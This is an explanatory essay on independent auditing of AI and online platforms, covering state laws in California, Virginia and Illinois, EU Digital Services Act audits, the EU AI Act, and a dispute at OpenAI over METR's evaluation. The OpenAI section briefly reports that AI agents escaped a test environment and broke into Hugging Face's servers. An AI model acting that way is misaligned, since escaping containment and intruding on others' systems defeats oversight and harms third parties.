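California's first law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to work out how to designate "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest.

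SB 813 states that developers do not have to hire one of these organisations. They may still want to, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This incentive is sensible, but it also makes lenient auditors more attractive. How well it works will depend largely on whether the agency uses its power to withdraw designations.

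The second law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. A registered auditor can't audit its own work or assign anyone to an audit who had significant responsibility for the same subject at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans job-seeking only during the audit, so an auditor can apply to the client as soon as the audit ends.

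AB 1405 requires auditors to state in their reports what they were unable to examine, which would have helped readers of New York City's bias audits. But auditors only have to give the report to the client. The public can look up an auditor's certifications and methods, and anyone can report misconduct. Before removing an auditor from the register, the agency must give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of AB 1405's, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

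Auditors don't have to pass an exam to register. The agency must publish a statement that it doesn't endorse registered auditors, but auditors must display their registration numbers in advertisements, and customers could easily mistake the numbers for a mark of quality.

Virginia's law only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible. The commission must study licensing only if it recommends such a framework. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, a campaigning group, overstates the law by describing it as an order to recommend licensing legislation, because the commission could recommend doing nothing.

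### A profession that doesn't exist yet

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not for the safety of frontier AI. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist".

The act's test of competence is also easy to pass. An audit firm must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models, so an accounting firm could presumably qualify by bringing in a few specialists. Brundage and colleagues warn that such specialists are scarce.

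The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to an earlier version of AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, the chamber's representative told a committee that the bill was "premature" because nobody had objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without such standards would "breed distrust".

Supporters reply that requiring audits by law will create a profession of AI auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date gives people roughly a year and a half to build expertise. The Transparency Coalition hopes that licensing will attract new audit firms to Virginia, and compares AI auditors to the accountants who audit large companies.

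The reply is convincing about the number of auditors, because few firms will train them before there is demand, but it is less convincing about their quality. When the EU required audits of online platforms, auditors did appear, but most came from accounting firms that were cautious about judging their clients.

### How the EU audits the largest platforms

The DSA requires audits of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (Google's response to an audit, 2025). These include Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Google Search. Many of them use AI to decide what people see. Platforms already published figures about their own conduct, but doubts about these figures led to repeated calls for outside checks (Zornetta, *Beyond Self-Reporting*, 2026).

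Each platform must hire and pay an independent auditor every year to check duties such as handling reports of illegal content and offering a feed that isn't based on a profile of the user. Platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to public health or civic debate.

For each duty, the auditor gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an auditor whose overall opinion is not positive must recommend specific fixes and a timetable. The platform publishes the audit and a response to the recommendations. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) notes that auditors are entitled to all relevant data. The EU's detailed audit rules also require auditors to run tests, including on algorithms, if they have "reasonable doubts" about compliance.

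According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), 18 of the 19 audits in the first round, published in late 2024, contained negative conclusions. Wikipedia's was the exception. In the second round, a year later, 19 platforms received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

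But one failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion can mean anything from a late form to a serious danger. In the second round, duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*. Auditors were much more lenient about systemic risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that most opinions on systemic risk duties were positive or positive with comments.

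### What the auditors declined to judge

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. They left important questions open in three areas.

Auditors often gave no opinion where the European Commission was already investigating. EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received no opinion on some of their systemic risk duties. The auditors explained that the Commission might hold important evidence they hadn't seen. Their industry group, the European Contact Group, had advised members not to judge in many such cases. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

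Holznagel finds no legal basis for these gaps. They left readers with the least information about the duties that most worried the regulator. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so a lack of access wasn't the cause. The DSA allows for elements that auditors are unable to audit, as long as they explain why, but that is a weak defence for skipping a duty entirely. An auditor could have reported what the available evidence showed and warned that the Commission might know more.

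The firms also avoided judging algorithms. In its audit of YouTube, EY declined to give any opinion or assurance on the design, running or monitoring of the platform's algorithms. EY's reason was that algorithms may work imprecisely or contain their programmers' biases, which Holznagel considers a reason to investigate them. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did inspect the code and documentation of YouTube's recommendation system, and confirmed that its main factors matched YouTube's public description. This check is useful but doesn't show whether the recommendations harm anyone.

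The third gap was that the audit did not assess how Meta, Facebook's owner, interpreted the law. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY stated in its audit report that defining ambiguous terms was Meta's responsibility. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook counts seven violations in a year as frequent, and then blocks the person's access in the affected area for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check whether Facebook applies it but can't conclude that it is too lenient.

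Holznagel gives an example of what this approach can miss. Facebook and Instagram have to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling. Campaigners complained that users had to keep choosing this feed because the setting didn't last. EY didn't mention the problem. Holznagel also found no sign that auditors had tested the platforms broadly, for instance by submitting many reports of illegal content and tracking the responses.

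Auditors had reason to be cautious, since the duties on systemic risk were new and there was no agreed way to measure compliance. At least three auditors recommended that a platform clarify when a new feature requires its own risk assessment, but didn't say whether any existing feature should have had one. The recitals to the audit rules, which Lexaris reproduces, also describe audits as only one of several sources of information for regulators. The reports still have some value. Facebook's definition of "frequently" became public through its audit, so critics and regulators can now challenge it.

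The Illinois audits could easily develop the same weakness, because auditors will check a developer against a framework the developer wrote, much as EY checked Facebook against Meta's definitions. The attorney general could reduce this risk by publishing guidance on what counts as an adequate framework before the first audits begin.

### X changes its auditor

The social network X had a more critical auditor in the first round, the consultancy FTI Consulting. FTI judged X's compliance with its systemic risk duties even though the Commission was investigating them, and it was the only auditor to give negative opinions on these duties. It reported that X hadn't properly assessed how its recommendations, advertising and use of data contributed to risk. X told FTI that it had assessed data risks separately, but never produced the assessment. X also had a policy of limiting the reach of borderline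 posts instead of removing them. FTI criticised X for treating this policy purely as a safeguard, without considering the harm that the remaining posts could do.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no opinion on the matters under investigation.

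Changing auditors isn't improper in itself, and some EU rules for other audits require it to keep auditors from getting too close to clients. X may also have had reasons it didn't publish. But Albert points out that of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and X's new auditor was silent where the previous one had reported negative findings. FTI's report could look harsh partly because X complied less well than its competitors, as Holznagel acknowledges.

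The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, so regulators can act without a useful audit. The fine didn't cover systemic risk, which the Commission was still investigating.

Illinois would allow a developer to do what X did. The act requires an annual audit but doesn't require the same firm to do it each year, and the developer doesn't have to explain a change of auditor. Legislators could require a developer that drops an auditor to publish its reasons and let the outgoing auditor respond. This would be a small burden and wouldn't stop a company from dropping an auditor that did poor work.

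### High-risk AI: the EU mostly trusts the developer

The EU chose a much lighter approach for most high-risk AI than for platforms. Under the AI Act, a developer must complete a "conformity assessment" before putting a high-risk system on the market. For uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring, the developer does this itself. It checks that its quality controls, technical documents and plans for monitoring the system comply with the act, then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark that appears on many products sold in Europe.

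An outside body does the assessment in a few cases, mainly for biometric systems whose developers haven't fully applied official technical standards and for AI in products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval under other EU laws. The developer of a CV-ranking tool could therefore certify its own product, and no outsider would have to see the evidence unless an authority asked for it.

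The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products until 2 August 2028.

The EU said it relied on developers to assess their own systems partly because outside certifiers had little experience with this kind of AI. Illinois faced the same shortage but decided to require audits anyway. The EU's choice avoids filling the market with unqualified auditors, but it gives firms less reason to train good ones. Self-assessment seems too weak as a permanent arrangement for a tool that affects whether people get a job.

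### OpenAI, METR and three dismissals

Even an auditor with a legal right to documents needs employees who can explain them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how easily an auditor can lose that help.

In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in the non-profit evaluator METR to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. METR published its findings at the end of August and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted this.

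On 9 October OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the two sides give different explanations. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but it didn't describe what the researchers had done.

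The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said nobody had given him more details. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the way the dismissals were handled had discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

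Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and he may still have shared something that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the rules and the messages. OpenAI also has good reason to limit what employees share, since details of its security could help an attacker.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals could make later evaluations harder. Auditors spend much of their time figuring out what a company's data means, and three visitors with six days on site can't do much of that without help from people who know which records exist. Employees who don't know exactly what their former colleagues did wrong may answer only the narrowest questions, and an evaluator would have trouble noticing what they left out.

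The Illinois act only partly addresses this. One provision protects employees who handle serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to state or federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it doesn't cover reports to auditors. Another forbids employers to retaliate against anyone who discloses a violation of the act in good faith. It doesn't limit who may receive the disclosure, so it could protect an employee who told an auditor about a violation.

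It would give less protection to an employee who told an auditor that a safety test was badly designed, because a bad test may not break the law. Legislators could protect truthful answers to an auditor's questions directly. They could also require developers, before an audit starts, to give employees and auditors the same written rules about what employees may share.
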